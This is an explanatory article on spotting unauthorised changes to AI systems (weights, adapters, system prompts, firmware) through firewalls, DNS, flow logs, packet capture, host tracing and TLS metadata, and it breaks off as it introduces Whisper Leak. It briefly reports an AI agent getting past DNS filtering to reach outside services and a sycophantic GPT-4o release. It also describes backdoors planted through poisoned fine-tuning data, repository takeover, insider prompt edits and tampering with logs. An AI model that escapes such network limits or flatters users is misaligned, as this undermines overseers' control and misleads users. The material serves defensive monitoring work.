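# Detecting unauthorised updates to AI systems from network traffic, and telling them from legitimate ones

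## What is an update to an AI system, and how does it arrive?

An update to an AI system is any change to the weights, software, settings, instructions or firmware of a system that is already in use. Operators make such changes frequently, for example to close a security hole or improve a model's behaviour. Most updates travel over a network and leave some trace in its traffic. Security teams want to use those traces to detect unauthorised updates among the many legitimate ones. Outsiders have a similar interest, such as a regulator who wants to know what entered a data centre. How much either can learn from the traffic depends on what an update consists of, how it travels and who could tamper with it on the way.

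### What can change

The bulk of a modern AI system is its weights, the numbers (also called parameters) that are set in training and determine how the model responds. Publishers commonly store each weight in two bytes, the fp16 format, so a model's size in bytes is about twice its number of parameters. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) uses figures of 2 GB for a model with one billion parameters and 14 GB for one with seven billion. An operator who is short of memory can quantise the model, which means rounding each weight to fewer bits. The quantised copy usually behaves much like the original, but its file is different throughout.

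Retraining all the weights is expensive, so many operators instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of an unchanged model and alters its behaviour. Anyone who wants to change what a model does without moving its full weights can move an adapter instead. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) describes two adapters, of 33.6 MB and 100.8 MB, that turn general models into chemistry specialists. *MinT* (Mind Lab, 2026) describes a service that keeps one base model in memory and moves only adapters, from a catalogue of a million.

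Besides the weights, an AI system includes the serving software, which loads the model and answers requests, and the many software packages it depends on. These run on top of drivers, which let the operating system use the graphics processors (GPUs), and firmware, the code stored inside the hardware itself. The system also includes a system prompt, a standing instruction in ordinary language that the operator places before every conversation, and settings, such as which model file to load.

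| What changes | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Full weights, 70 billion parameters, fp16 | 140 GB |
| The same model quantised to four bits | about 35 GB |
| Adapter | tens to hundreds of MB |
| Serving software with its dependencies | several GB |
| GPU driver | hundreds of MB |
| Firmware for one component | a few MB to a hundred or so |
| System prompt | a few KB |
| One setting | a few bytes |

Software, drivers and firmware vary a good deal between vendors, so their rows are orders of magnitude only.

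A system prompt is tens of millions of times smaller than the full weights, but the effect of changing it is not proportionally smaller. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the company found a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. The company first edited the system prompt, which it says quickly removed much of the harm. Going back to the previous weights took about 24 hours. A monitor that looks only for large transfers would miss a system prompt edit.

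### From publisher to machine

Suppose that a laboratory publishes a new version of a 70-billion-parameter model, and that a bank runs this model on its own servers.

The laboratory first computes a digest of each weight file. A digest is a short value, often 32 bytes, that a cryptographic hash function derives from the file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file changes the digest, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The laboratory may then create a digital signature from the digests, using a private key that only it should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files.

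Next the laboratory uploads the files to a repository, a server that stores published files under names. This may be a public hub such as Hugging Face or a company's private storage. The files a name refers to often change, so "latest version" may refer to different files tomorrow than it does today.

The details at the bank's end depend on the software. Kliukovkin describes the process in KServe, an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes, a system for starting and stopping programs across many machines. The bank's configuration holds an address for the model. When Kubernetes starts a new copy of the service, a helper program runs first, reads the address, downloads the weights to local disk and exits. The model server then loads the weights from the disk and begins to answer requests.

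The download consists of packets, chunks of data that on most networks hold up to about 1,500 bytes, each with a header giving the sender's and receiver's addresses. Moving 140 GB takes nearly 100 million packets. A connection is the series of packets that two programs on two machines exchange in one session. Most connections today use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the contents and lets the downloading machine check that it has reached the intended server. TLS protects the file only while it travels. If the repository holds the wrong file, TLS will deliver that file intact, so digests and signatures are also needed.

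A download on this path can happen without an update. When the weights come from ordinary object storage, KServe keeps no reusable copy on the machine, so every new copy of the service downloads them again. If the bank starts ten more copies on a busy afternoon, they produce 1.4 TB of model traffic, but the model stays the same. The model can also change without a download. If the bank packages its models as container images (the standard bundles in which Kubernetes distributes software), each machine keeps the images it has already downloaded, so switching back to an older version may need no download. And if the configured address uses "latest", the next restart installs whatever the laboratory has published since, even if nobody at the bank decided to update.

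An update to a model does not cross the networks of customers who use it through its maker's own service. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the same web address led to a different model, and only the networks on OpenAI's side carried the new weights.

### Fetched and pushed updates

In the bank's case, the receiving machine opened the connection and fetched the files. Most updates work this way, including operating-system packages, drivers and published weights. Firewalls usually let machines inside an organisation open connections outward but refuse connections from outside. A repository that waits for requests also needs no list of the machines it serves. Fetching updates this way helps defenders, because a server should fetch from only a few places and the operator can list them.

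Pushing, where the sender starts the transfer, mostly happens inside a data centre. Network engineers call traffic between machines inside a data centre east-west traffic, and traffic between the data centre and the outside world north-south traffic. The heaviest east-west updates come from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights according to the scores. One group of machines trains the model while another runs the current version to produce attempts, so the first group must repeatedly send new weights to the second. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a set-up in which the trainer sends about 260 GB of weights to six inference engines (the programs that run the model) after every training step. The whole exchange takes 15 to 18 seconds, but the network transfer takes less than a second per receiving machine. Gathering,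 converting and loading the weights takes up most of the rest.

*fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cut the exchange to 1.3 seconds for models with a trillion parameters. It uses remote direct memory access, in which one machine's network card writes directly into another machine's memory, in this case GPU memory. The data bypass the receiving machine's operating system, so ordinary logging software there may record very little. Inference machines can also pull weights during training instead of having them pushed. In *RLBoost* (2025), each machine pulls the newest weights when it is ready for them, so a slow connection does not delay the others. *RLBoost* also notes that GPU clusters typically keep a separate high-capacity network for traffic between GPUs. A sensor at the data centre's border cannot observe this internal traffic, which routinely includes transfers that would be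 unusual at the border.

Some updates combine the two methods, with a pushed command and a fetched file. The *LoRA Adapters* page in the documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, shows how to load an adapter into a running server with a short request that gives a name and a file path. Another option replaces an existing adapter under the same name. With an optional plug-in, the server downloads an adapter from Hugging Face when a user requests one that is not yet loaded. The page warns against runtime loading in production except in an "isolated, fully trusted environment". NVIDIA's documentation for its serving software, Dynamo, describes a similar request that gives the address from which the server should load the adapter. Unencrypted connections to storage are off by default in Dynamo.

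In such systems, a message of a few hundred bytes changes the model, and any large transfer comes afterwards, possibly much later, from a different server. The service in *MinT* fetches an adapter from shared storage when a request needs it and the service no longer has a local copy, so the time of the transfer can depend on when a user sends a request rather than when someone approved the adapter.

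### Authorised, authentic and benign

A "legitimate" update can mean one that is authorised, authentic or benign, and people often don't say which they mean. An update is authorised if the people responsible for the system approved it through their own process. It is authentic if it comes unaltered from the publisher it names. It is benign if nobody made it to harm or misuse the system that receives it; otherwise it is malicious. An update can have any one of these three properties and lack another.

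If the bank's engineers round the laboratory's weights to four bits, test the result and approve it under the model's original name, the update is authorised and benign but not authentic, because the file no longer matches anything the laboratory released. If a server with "latest" in its configuration restarts and installs the laboratory's newest release before the bank has reviewed it, that update is authentic and, as far as anyone knows, benign, but it is not authorised. If an intruder at the laboratory plants a backdoor in the model before the laboratory signs it, the update is malicious but still authentic, because the signature is valid. It is also authorised if the bank's reviewers miss the backdoor and approve the update. Attackers have planted backdoors in ordinary software in much the same way.

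An unauthorised update can leave a model's weights unchanged. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI, Grok's maker, blamed an unauthorised change. According to the xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduced, someone changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 in the morning and bypassed the company's code review. xAI promised new measures to control how its employees could modify the prompt. This suggests that someone made the change through internal access, in which case a check on the prompt's origin would probably have passed it.

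The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was authorised and authentic, because OpenAI built, reviewed and released it, and nothing suggests that anyone meant harm. The updated model nevertheless flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on its formal evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, both of which looked good. "Benign" here describes only the purpose of an update, so a benign update can still do damage.

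Each property requires different evidence. Anyone who has the file, the signature and the right public key can test authenticity. Authorisation can be checked only against the operator's records. Whether an update is benign depends on what it does and why somebody made it, and neither a valid signature nor an approval shows that it is benign.

### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker on the network path controls equipment between the repository and the receiving machine. If the connection is unencrypted, or the machine does not properly check the server's identity, the attacker can replace the file in transit. If the connection is properly secured with TLS, the attacker can only see that it takes place, slow it down or cut it off. Cutting it off can itself be an attack, because a machine that never receives a security fix remains vulnerable.

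Control of the repository is worth more to an attacker, who can then swap the weights, point "latest" at a different file, rewrite the digest published beside the download or delete the signature. TLS will still deliver the result intact. Because a signature can be deleted, the design that Kliukovkin proposes for KServe can refuse to start a service whose signature is missing, as well as one whose signature is wrong. The attacker cannot sign a new file in the publisher's name. However, an old release with a known weakness still has a valid signature, as does any other model from the same publisher, and the attacker can serve either unless the check also covers the model's name and version. An operator's internal repository is also a target. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, point out that one poisoned model there compromises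 every deployment that draws on it.

An attacker who controls the publisher's account can issue a new release, which every machine set to follow "latest" will eventually download. If the attacker also has the publisher's signing key, the release can pass as authentic, coming from the usual server, at the usual size, with a valid signature. Sometimes the attacker needs neither. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that automatically fine-tunes its model on incoming data. The attacker slips in training examples that reward the model for bypassing a safety filter whenever certain trigger words appear, and the pipeline then deploys the new weights without anyone reviewing what changed.

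The last position is inside the operator's own organisation, held by either a disloyal employee or an outsider with stolen staff credentials. From here an attacker can edit the system prompt, point a setting to another model file or, with full control of the serving machine, alter the model's state in memory. Depending on their role, they may also be able to approve their own update, switch off the signature check or add a trusted key. Kliukovkin excludes attackers who can rewrite the deployment configuration from his threat model, arguing that no check on the model file can help against them. An insider's update may cross the network as a few kilobytes between two internal machines, or arrive on a portable drive and not cross the network at all.

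## What can firewalls, logs and tracing tools show about an update?

An operator who wants to know which updates have reached a machine can usually start with tools already installed for other purposes. Firewalls allow or block connections, several kinds of log record which connections took place, and tracing programs record what happened on the machine itself. Together they show a large download from outside in good detail, but nearly all of them can miss a changed system prompt.

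### Firewalls and allow-lists

A firewall stands between two networks and allows or blocks connections according to rules. The rules usually refer to addresses and ports. A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine, and 443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic. For each connection it allows or blocks, the firewall can log the time, the addresses and ports, and the rule that applied.

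Firewalls usually block inbound connections, but this does little against a malicious update, because machines fetch most of their updates themselves. When one of the bank's servers requests weights from a repository, the server opens the connection, and the firewall records the addresses and ports in a table of open connections. It then lets in any packet that matches an entry in the table, because otherwise nobody inside could load a web page. All 140 GB of the model are therefore let in as replies to the server's own request.

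To control such updates, the bank has to restrict outbound connections. With an allow-list, the firewall permits connections only to listed destinations. This suits a model server, which needs very few: a repository, perhaps a package server and somewhere to send its logs. Blocked attempts are also useful evidence, since a model server has little reason to contact an unlisted address.

An allow-list restricts which servers a machine can contact, but not which files it can download from them. If the list includes a public hub such as Hugging Face, the firewall allows downloads of any model on the hub, including one that an attacker has just uploaded. Many operators therefore let their model servers contact only an internal mirror, a single machine that fetches approved files from outside. An attacker must then get a file onto the mirror, but the firewall will still allow anything the mirror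 serves, as well as any change that comes from an administrator's permitted machine.

### DNS logs and traceroute

Firewall logs often contain only numerical addresses, and one address can serve thousands of websites. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into these addresses, and most programs use it before they connect. A DNS log records the time, the machine that sent the query, the name it looked up and the answer. If the bank's server looks up an unfamiliar name and then downloads 140 GB, an investigator can start with the name in the log.

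A DNS log entry names the server, so downloads of two different models from the same hub produce the same entry. A download may also leave no entry. Machines cache the answer to a lookup for minutes or hours, and a second download in that time needs no new lookup. A program that already has the server's IP address does not need one either. A program can also send its lookups over an encrypted connection to a DNS server outside the operator's control.

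Some operators use DNS as a filter by setting their DNS server to translate only names on a list. A 2026 incident at an AI laboratory showed that DNS filtering alone does not reliably stop an AI agent from reaching outside services.

An investigator can run traceroute, a program that lists the routers on the way to a suspicious address. Every packet carries a counter, which each router lowers by one. The router that brings the counter to zero discards the packet and normally sends back an error message. Traceroute sends packets with the counter set to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, and collects the routers' addresses from the errors. This gives the current path from the investigator to the server. The update travelled in the opposite direction, perhaps days earlier, and may have taken a different route.

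Traceroute does not identify who sent an update. The final address belongs to whoever runs the server, often a cloud company with many customers. If an attacker publishes a malicious model from a stolen account, the model comes from the usual server, and traceroute gives the same result as for a genuine release.

### Flow records

A flow record lists a connection's addresses, ports, times and byte counts, but none of its content. Routers commonly produce these records in Cisco's NetFlow format or the standard IPFIX format. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that share certain properties and pass an observation point within a given time. These properties are traditionally the two addresses, the two ports and the transport protocol. Together they identify one direction of a connection, so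 a download produces one record for the requests and another for the replies.

Flow records take little storage, but on large networks they are often estimates. Google Cloud's documentation, *VPC Flow Logs*, explains that the company's flow-logging service examines only a sample of packets and scales up the result. Customers cannot set the sampling rate, which depends on how busy the physical machine is. A Google Cloud white paper, also titled *VPC Flow Logs* (Sachs and Raz, 2025), gives the example of a very busy machine on which the service samples one packet in 1,000.

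They also give a formula for the error. If the service has sampled *c* packets of a flow, then with 95% confidence the estimated number of packets is within about

196 / √*c* per cent

of the true number. With 100 sampled packets the estimate can be off by about 20%, and with 10,000 by about 2%. Byte counts have a larger error when packets vary a lot in size. In a big download nearly all the data packets are full, so the byte count is about as good as the packet count. A very short connection may leave no record, because the service may not sample any of its packets.

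Other gaps depend on the provider. Google Cloud samples outgoing packets before it applies firewall rules, so a flow record can describe an attempt that the firewall then blocked. It samples incoming packets after it applies the rules, so blocked attempts from outside leave no flow record. The records don't show which side opened the connection, and Google Cloud keeps them for only 30 days by default, which is too short if the operator discovers an intrusion months later.

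Flow logs from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, leave out some traffic. According to AWS's *Flow log limitations*, they exclude requests to Amazon's own DNS server, so an operator needs a separate DNS log to learn which names its machines looked up. They also exclude traffic to the instance metadata service, from which a machine can collect start-up settings. AWS may skip other records when it runs short of capacity.

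Even a complete and accurate flow record may not show whether someone changed an AI system. In AWS's *Flow log record examples*, a sample record describes a connection to port 22, which administrators use to control machines remotely. The connection lasted 112 seconds and carried 54 packets totalling 8,855 bytes. An administrator could leave a record like that by rewriting the system prompt or just by reading it.

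### Protocol logs and full packet capture

Zeek, an open-source network monitor, keeps more detail. It reads a copy of the traffic, recognises common protocols and writes a log for each, with an identifier that links the entries for one connection. The *conn.log* page of Zeek's manual gives an example from June 2020. A machine sent 62 bytes to a DNS server and received 141. An eighth of a second later it opened a web connection to another address, sent 77 bytes, received 295 and closed the connection normally. The records also show which side opened each connection and whether the sensor missed any data.

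Zeek's log of TLS connections has a field for the server's name, according to a reference sheet from ICIR, a networking research centre. Zeek can also record the name, type, size and digest of files that cross the network unencrypted, according to the DFIR Field Manual, an anonymous handbook for investigators. A digest would be far better evidence than a size, because an analyst could compare it with the one the publisher released. But the sensor has to read the file to compute the digest, and TLS normally prevents that.

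The recorded size of a transfer can also be wrong. Zeek calculates its main byte counts from the sequence numbers that machines use to put packets in order, and according to its documentation, these counts may be inaccurate for large connections. Sequence numbers start again from zero after about 4.3 GB, which happens 32 times in a 140 GB download over one connection. Zeek also keeps a separate count based on the lengths given in the packet headers, which can be used to check the main one.

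Full packet capture keeps the packets themselves. In the example from Zeek's manual, the captured packets show that the 77 bytes are a readable request that names the website and the program that asked for it. The request is readable because the connection was unencrypted. If it had used TLS, most of the captured data would be scrambled.

Full packet captures are also hard to store. A 10 Gb/s link running at full speed produces 108 TB a day. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by nacicankaya, estimates that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs exchanges roughly 600 Gb/s with the outside world, which would come to about 6,500 TB a day. Operators can keep full captures only briefly, or keep just the start of each packet.

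### Tracing on the machine itself

Network logs identify machines, but an investigator often needs to know which program on the machine opened a connection. On Linux, an administrator can find this out with eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever a chosen event occurs. The event might be a program opening a connection, starting another program or writing to a file. One simple tracer, tcpconnect, prints the name and ID of the process behind each new connection, along with the addresses and the port.

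More elaborate tracers can link several events, such as a download helper contacting the repository at 14:02 and writing a file, and the model server opening that file two minutes later. Some can also attach to the encryption library and copy data before the library encrypts it or after it decrypts it. This captures the contents of TLS traffic, but the tracer then handles confidential data and needs protection itself.

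The process that opens a connection is sometimes fetching the update for another process. Kliukovkin explains that in KServe, the download helper fetches models from object storage, but the container runtime (the software that starts and stops containers) fetches models packaged as images. A trace of an image download will show the container runtime, regardless of which service requested the model. If an attacker takes over a legitimate program, the attacker's activity will also appear under that program's name. When weights arrive by remote direct memory access, an eBPF tracer may record little more than the connection setup.

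Host tools can also record changes that involve no download. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching for unauthorised writes to model files, programs that try to attach to the model server's memory, and unexpected changes to settings such as the path of the model file. They would also raise an alert when anything other than the authorised build system uploads to the internal repository or changes a label there. A flow record would contain none of this, except perhaps a short connection at about the right time.

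### Three updates in the logs

Suppose the bank makes three changes over a 10 Gb/s network. A model server downloads 140 GB of weights from a repository, then a 100 MB adapter from the same repository. Later, an engineer's machine sends the model server a new 10 kB system prompt. Each transfer uses one TLS connection and ordinary packets carrying about 1,450 bytes of data. Transmission time is the size in bits divided by the link speed, so the weights take 140 × 10⁹ × 8 / 10¹⁰ = 112 seconds.

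The records might look like this, with made-up names and times:

| | Weights | Adapter | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup | models.example.com | models.example.com | llm-7.bank.example |
| Connection opened | 14:02:10 | 14:20:31 | 15:05:44 |
| Opened by | model server | model server | engineer's machine |
| Opened to | repository, port 443 | repository, port 443 | model server, port 443 |
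| Bytes sent by opener | about 2,000 | about 2,000 | about 12,000 |
| Bytes sent in reply | 140 billion | 100 million | about 5,000 |
| Packets carrying the update | 97 million | 69,000 | 7 |
| Time on the wire | 112 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 8 microseconds |
| Packets sampled at 1 in 1,000 | about 97,000 | about 69 | probably none |
| Error in estimated packet count | 0.6% | 24% | no estimate |

The durations in a real log would be longer. For the system prompt, opening the connection takes longer than sending the data, even inside one building. For the weights, the disk may be the bottleneck. In Kliukovkin's tests, which used a fairly slow disk, a service took about 39 minutes to download 140 GB from object storage and answer its first request.

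A download of the weights is easy to notice on almost any network. nacicankaya estimates that a cluster of 256 GPUs serving a large language model sends out 0.77 Gb/s, based on about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) a second at about 250 bytes each. The weights arrive at 13 times that rate, and in the opposite direction. An attacker could avoid a spike in traffic by spreading the download over a whole day, at about 13 Mb/s, but an analyst who added up the day's records would still find 140 GB from one server.

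The adapter is harder to pick out. It is about as large as one second of the cluster's ordinary output, and on most networks a 100 MB download could as easily be a driver or part of a container image. The record of the download will still stand out if the model server rarely fetches anything, but not if the server loads adapters whenever users ask for them.

The system prompt contains no more data than 40 streamed tokens, which the cluster sends in about a tenth of a millisecond. A customer who pastes a few pages of text into a question sends about as much to the same port on the same server. On a network that samples one packet in 1,000, a connection of 20 packets, including setup and close, leaves a flow record about 2% of the time. Zeek would record the connection if a sensor covered that part of the network. The entry would be distinguished by its source, an engineer's machine, but an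 engineer may connect to the server dozens of times a day.

A large download is also poor evidence that the weights have changed, because with ordinary object storage, every extra copy of a service that starts at a busy time downloads them all again. Kliukovkin measured nearly 41 minutes for each repeat at 140 GB. His download helper also ran out of memory at this size, and Kubernetes kept stopping it until he quadrupled its memory limit. Faults like this can cause more large transfers, some of them incomplete, with no change to the model. In a flow record, a repeat download of the old weights looks the same as a download of new weights of the same size. To tell them apart, an operator needs other information, such as a digest or a list of approved updates to compare with the traffic.

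### Sensor placement and blind spots

A sensor records only the traffic that passes it. Data-centre networks have several levels, from the machines in one rack up to the links that leave the building, and nacicankaya notes that a sensor at one level misses traffic that stays below it. This matters most for AI hardware, because much of its traffic stays within local groups of machines. Some of Google's groups contain more than 9,000 AI chips, so an entire training run could take place without passing a sensor between groups. Google Cloud's flow logs also omit traffic between two containers on the same machine unless the operator turns on a setting.

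Updates that use cached images leave the least trace. In Kliukovkin's tests, a machine that already held a 140 GB model image started another copy of the service in under 12 seconds. If an intruder switches the bank back to an older model whose image is still on the machine, the only traffic may be the short command to switch.

When servers load a model from shared storage, traffic at the network border doesn't show which servers use it or when. The bank may download a model once and save it on a storage system from which 50 servers load it. A sensor at the border records one download, possibly weeks before any server runs the model. If someone inside later replaces the file on the storage system, the border sensor records nothing. A tap between the servers and the storage would record both the replacement and the loading, which is why nacicankaya ranks that connection as the second place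 to monitor, after the border.

Firmware often travels over a separate network. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, which describes the company's DGX SuperPOD clusters, lists one network for communication between GPUs, one for storage and two for management. One of the management networks is "out-of-band", meaning separate from the network the machine's own operating system uses. It connects to the baseboard management controller, a small computer inside each server that can restart the machine and typically install firmware, even when the main system is off. Neither an eBPF tracer on the main operating system nor a sensor on the ordinary network can detect this controller's connections.

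Operators can also be wrong about which routes exist, and they are unlikely to put a sensor on a route they don't know about. In incidents at AI laboratories in 2026, staff believed test environments were isolated when they still had a working route to the internet.

An intruder with full control of a server can delete or alter its logs, or stop the tracer. The usual defence is to copy each log entry immediately to a machine the intruder does not control. This protects entries already sent, but the intruder can make the server send false ones from then on. A sensor elsewhere on the network would still record the server's real connections, so the two sets of records would not match.

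An intruder who controls only the server cannot tamper with cloud flow logs, but one who has taken over the operator's cloud account can. Google Cloud lets customers filter their flow logs, so such an intruder could set a filter that excludes a particular machine. AWS does not allow changes to an existing flow log, so the intruder would have to delete it and perhaps create another, which is easier to notice. The operator controls all of these logs and could alter them, so an outside inspector would want taps that the operator cannot tamper with.

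## What does encryption hide, and what stays visible?

TLS encrypts most of the traffic that could carry an update. *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 95.1% of requests to Cloudflare's network from July to September 2026 used HTTPS, the form of web traffic that TLS protects. Cloudflare delivers content for millions of websites. HTTPS was used for 98.9% of requests from people and 88.3% of those from automated programs. Programs fetch most updates, so the lower figure is probably the better guide, although it also counts web crawlers and other bots. Someone who records an encrypted download cannot read the file, but can still learn a good deal about the transfer.

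### A TLS 1.3 connection step by step

Suppose the bank's server downloads a model from models.example.com over TLS 1.3, the current version. An analyst records the packets with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link.

The server first looks up the repository's address. Ordinary DNS is unencrypted, so the analyst can read the repository's name in the query. The server then connects to that address. The IP addresses of both machines stay readable throughout because routers need them to deliver the packets. The ports also stay readable.

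The server's first TLS message, the ClientHello, lists the TLS versions and encryption methods the server supports. It also begins a key exchange, in which the two sides agree on secret keys without sending them. Because they have no shared key yet, the ClientHello normally travels unencrypted. It names the site the server wants, in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI), so that a machine hosting many sites can pick the right certificate. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) describes this name and the destination address as the main clues an eavesdropper would use to pick out valuable TLS 1.3 connections.

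The repository answers with a ServerHello, which gives the chosen encryption method and completes the key exchange. The analyst can read this message too, but both sides encrypt everything they send after it. The repository then sends its certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular name, and a signature proving that it holds the matching private key. The bank's server checks both, confirms the connection and sends its request. The file name is inside this encrypted request, so the analyst knows which repository the server contacted but not which model it requested.

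The file then arrives in records that each hold up to 16,384 bytes of data, so a 140 GB download takes about 8.5 million of them. Each record starts with a short readable header that gives its length, and the analyst can also note its direction and time of arrival. According to *SoK*, a survey of programs that classify encrypted traffic (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), such programs can learn nothing from TLS 1.3's encrypted data except its length.

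TLS 1.2 revealed more than TLS 1.3 because the server sent its certificate unencrypted, so an analyst could read the site's name there even if the ClientHello left it out. TLS 1.2 also allowed a type of key exchange that let anyone with the server's private key decrypt recorded traffic. Some organisations used this to inspect connections to their own servers. TLS 1.3 removed that key exchange, so decrypting a recorded connection now requires that connection's own keys, which an operator could choose to keep for an auditor.

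Few connections still use the older version. *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's provisional figures for that quarter, in which TLS 1.2 accounted for 6.1% of encrypted requests and TLS 1.3 for 72.7%. Almost all the rest used QUIC, a newer transport protocol with TLS 1.3 built in.

### Client fingerprints

The ClientHello can also help identify the program that sent it. Programs list different encryption methods and extensions (optional fields, such as the server name), mostly because they use different encryption libraries. JA3, which engineers at Salesforce published in 2017, combines five parts of the ClientHello into a 32-character fingerprint: the TLS version, the encryption methods, the extensions and two lists of settings for elliptic-curve cryptography.

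JA3 depends on the order of the lists, so when Chrome began shuffling its extensions for every connection in 2023, one browser produced a different JA3 fingerprint each time. JA4, which the security company FoxIO released the same year, sorts the encryption methods and extensions before hashing them. A JA4 fingerprint also starts with a prefix that an analyst can read directly. For example, "t13d1516h2" means that the client connected over TCP, offered TLS 1.3, named a site, listed 15 encryption methods and 16 extensions, and asked for the web protocol HTTP/2.

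A model server runs few programs, so an unfamiliar fingerprint on a connection to the usual repository is worth investigating. An intruder may be downloading a model with their own tool, or someone may have upgraded the encryption library. A familiar fingerprint doesn't rule out an intruder, because many programs share a fingerprint when they share a library, and an attacker can copy a legitimate program's fingerprint or use that program.

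### Hiding the server's name

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) removes the site's name from the readable part of the connection. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues) defines the method, which became an internet standard in March 2026. The client first gets the hosting provider's public key, usually through DNS. It uses this key to encrypt an inner ClientHello message containing the site's real name, then puts that message inside an outer ClientHello containing a harmless name. The provider decrypts the inner message and completes the connection to the right site, while an analyst on the network can read only the outer name. Cloudflare, for example, uses the outer name cloudflare-ech.com for all its sites (Ristić, 2026, *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*).

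ECH achieves little without encrypted DNS, because an unencrypted lookup reveals the domain name just before the connection starts. Encrypted DNS hides the lookup from the network, but the DNS server that answers it can still log the name. The bank can therefore still log its machines' lookups if it runs that server and they use no other.

Neither technique hides the address of the laboratory's repository, which identifies the repository if no other site shares that address. ECH helps hide which site the server contacted when many sites share an address, as they do on a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers that distributes files for many publishers. The analyst then knows which CDN the server contacted, but has to guess the site from the sizes and timing of the packets.

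| | TLS 1.2, ordinary DNS | TLS 1.3, ordinary DNS | TLS 1.3 with ECH and encrypted DNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses and ports | visible | visible | visible |
| Name in the DNS lookup | visible | visible | hidden |
| Name in the ClientHello | visible | visible | only a substitute |
| Client fingerprint | visible | visible | visible, from the outer message |
| Server's certificate | visible | hidden | hidden |
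| Record lengths, timing, direction | visible | visible | visible |
| File name and content | hidden | hidden | hidden |

Most sites do not yet support ECH. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues) reports that 8.2% of 13.4 million domains offered it in February 2025, and that Cloudflare hosted 99.99% of those. Between April and September 2025, about one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day, but these were a tiny share of all connections. Each day over TCP, Firefox made roughly 180 million real ECH connections and more than 60 billion with a dummy ECH field. Browsers send the dummy field so that networks cannot block ECH without also blocking ordinary traffic.

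According to Ristić, Cloudflare was still the only provider to support ECH in April 2026, although OpenSSL, the encryption library on most servers, had just added it. Many programs that fetch updates use OpenSSL, often in versions several years old, so most of them probably still send the site's name unencrypted.

Encrypted DNS is harder to count because one common form, DNS over HTTPS, looks much like ordinary web traffic. Firefox made DNS over HTTPS the default for users in the United States in 2020. Servers in a data centre more often use the DNS server their operator provides.

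A download can also reveal the server name after a successful ECH connection. Hajda and colleagues loaded 150,778 sites that advertised ECH. On 8.9% of them, at least one request to the same domain lacked ECH or encrypted DNS, and the figure rose to 14.8% with redirects included. Model hubs commonly redirect downloads to a separate storage server, which may not support ECH even if the hub does.

### Recognising a file by its length

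Encryption barely changes the size of a file. With the usual TLS 1.3 encryption methods, each record adds 22 bytes to the data it holds, including the header. A file of *n* bytes therefore takes up about

*n* + 22 × ⌈*n* / 16,384⌉

bytes, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of records. For an adapter of 100.8 MB, the addition comes to about 135,000 bytes. An analyst can subtract it exactly, because every record's length is readable. The result is the size of the file plus the repository's response headers, which usually take up some hundreds of bytes.

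Public repositories generally list the sizes of their files, so the analyst can look for one that matches the length of the download. A match is more reliable when there are fewer candidates. If *N* files have sizes spread evenly over a range of *R* bytes, and the analyst knows the length to within *e* bytes either way, then about 2*eN*/*R* files will match by chance. With 10,000 software packages spread over 100 MB and an uncertainty of 500 bytes, only about 0.1 files will match by chance, so a match will usually be the right one. The analyst needs exact byte counts for this, so sampled flow records are far too rough.

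This method works poorly for model weights because their file sizes cluster. The number of weights and their format determine almost all of a file's size. If an attacker trains a backdoor into the laboratory's 70-billion-parameter model, the new file has as many weights as the old one and can have exactly the same length. A match in length shows that the bank probably downloaded some version of this model, but not that it downloaded the laboratory's version. A mismatch is more useful, since a complete file of the wrong length cannot be the approved one.

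Ordinary features of downloads make the length harder to use:

- **Compression.** If the repository compresses files before sending them, the analyst has to compress a copy of each candidate in the same way to know what length to expect.
- **Padding.** TLS 1.3 allows the sender to add zeros inside the encrypted part of a record. If a repository rounded every download up to the next gigabyte, all files between 13 and 14 GB would look alike. The price is up to a gigabyte of wasted traffic per download.
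- **Parallel downloads.** Publishers usually split large models into files of a few gigabytes. Download tools fetch several at once, and sometimes fetch pieces of one file over separate connections. The analyst then has to work out which connections belong together, although their total may still match the size of the model. A tool that resumes an interrupted download transfers less than the full size.
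- **Shared content networks.** If the repository sits behind a CDN and ECH hides its name, the file could belong to any of the CDN's customers. With a million candidates instead of 10,000, the same formula gives ten chance matches instead of 0.1.

### Whisper Leak

A download mostly reveals its total length, because nearly all its records are full. A chatbot's answer reveals more, because language models generate text one token at a time and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. An eavesdropper can therefore record the size and timing of hundreds of small pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tested whether these sizes and timings were enough to identify a conversation's topic.

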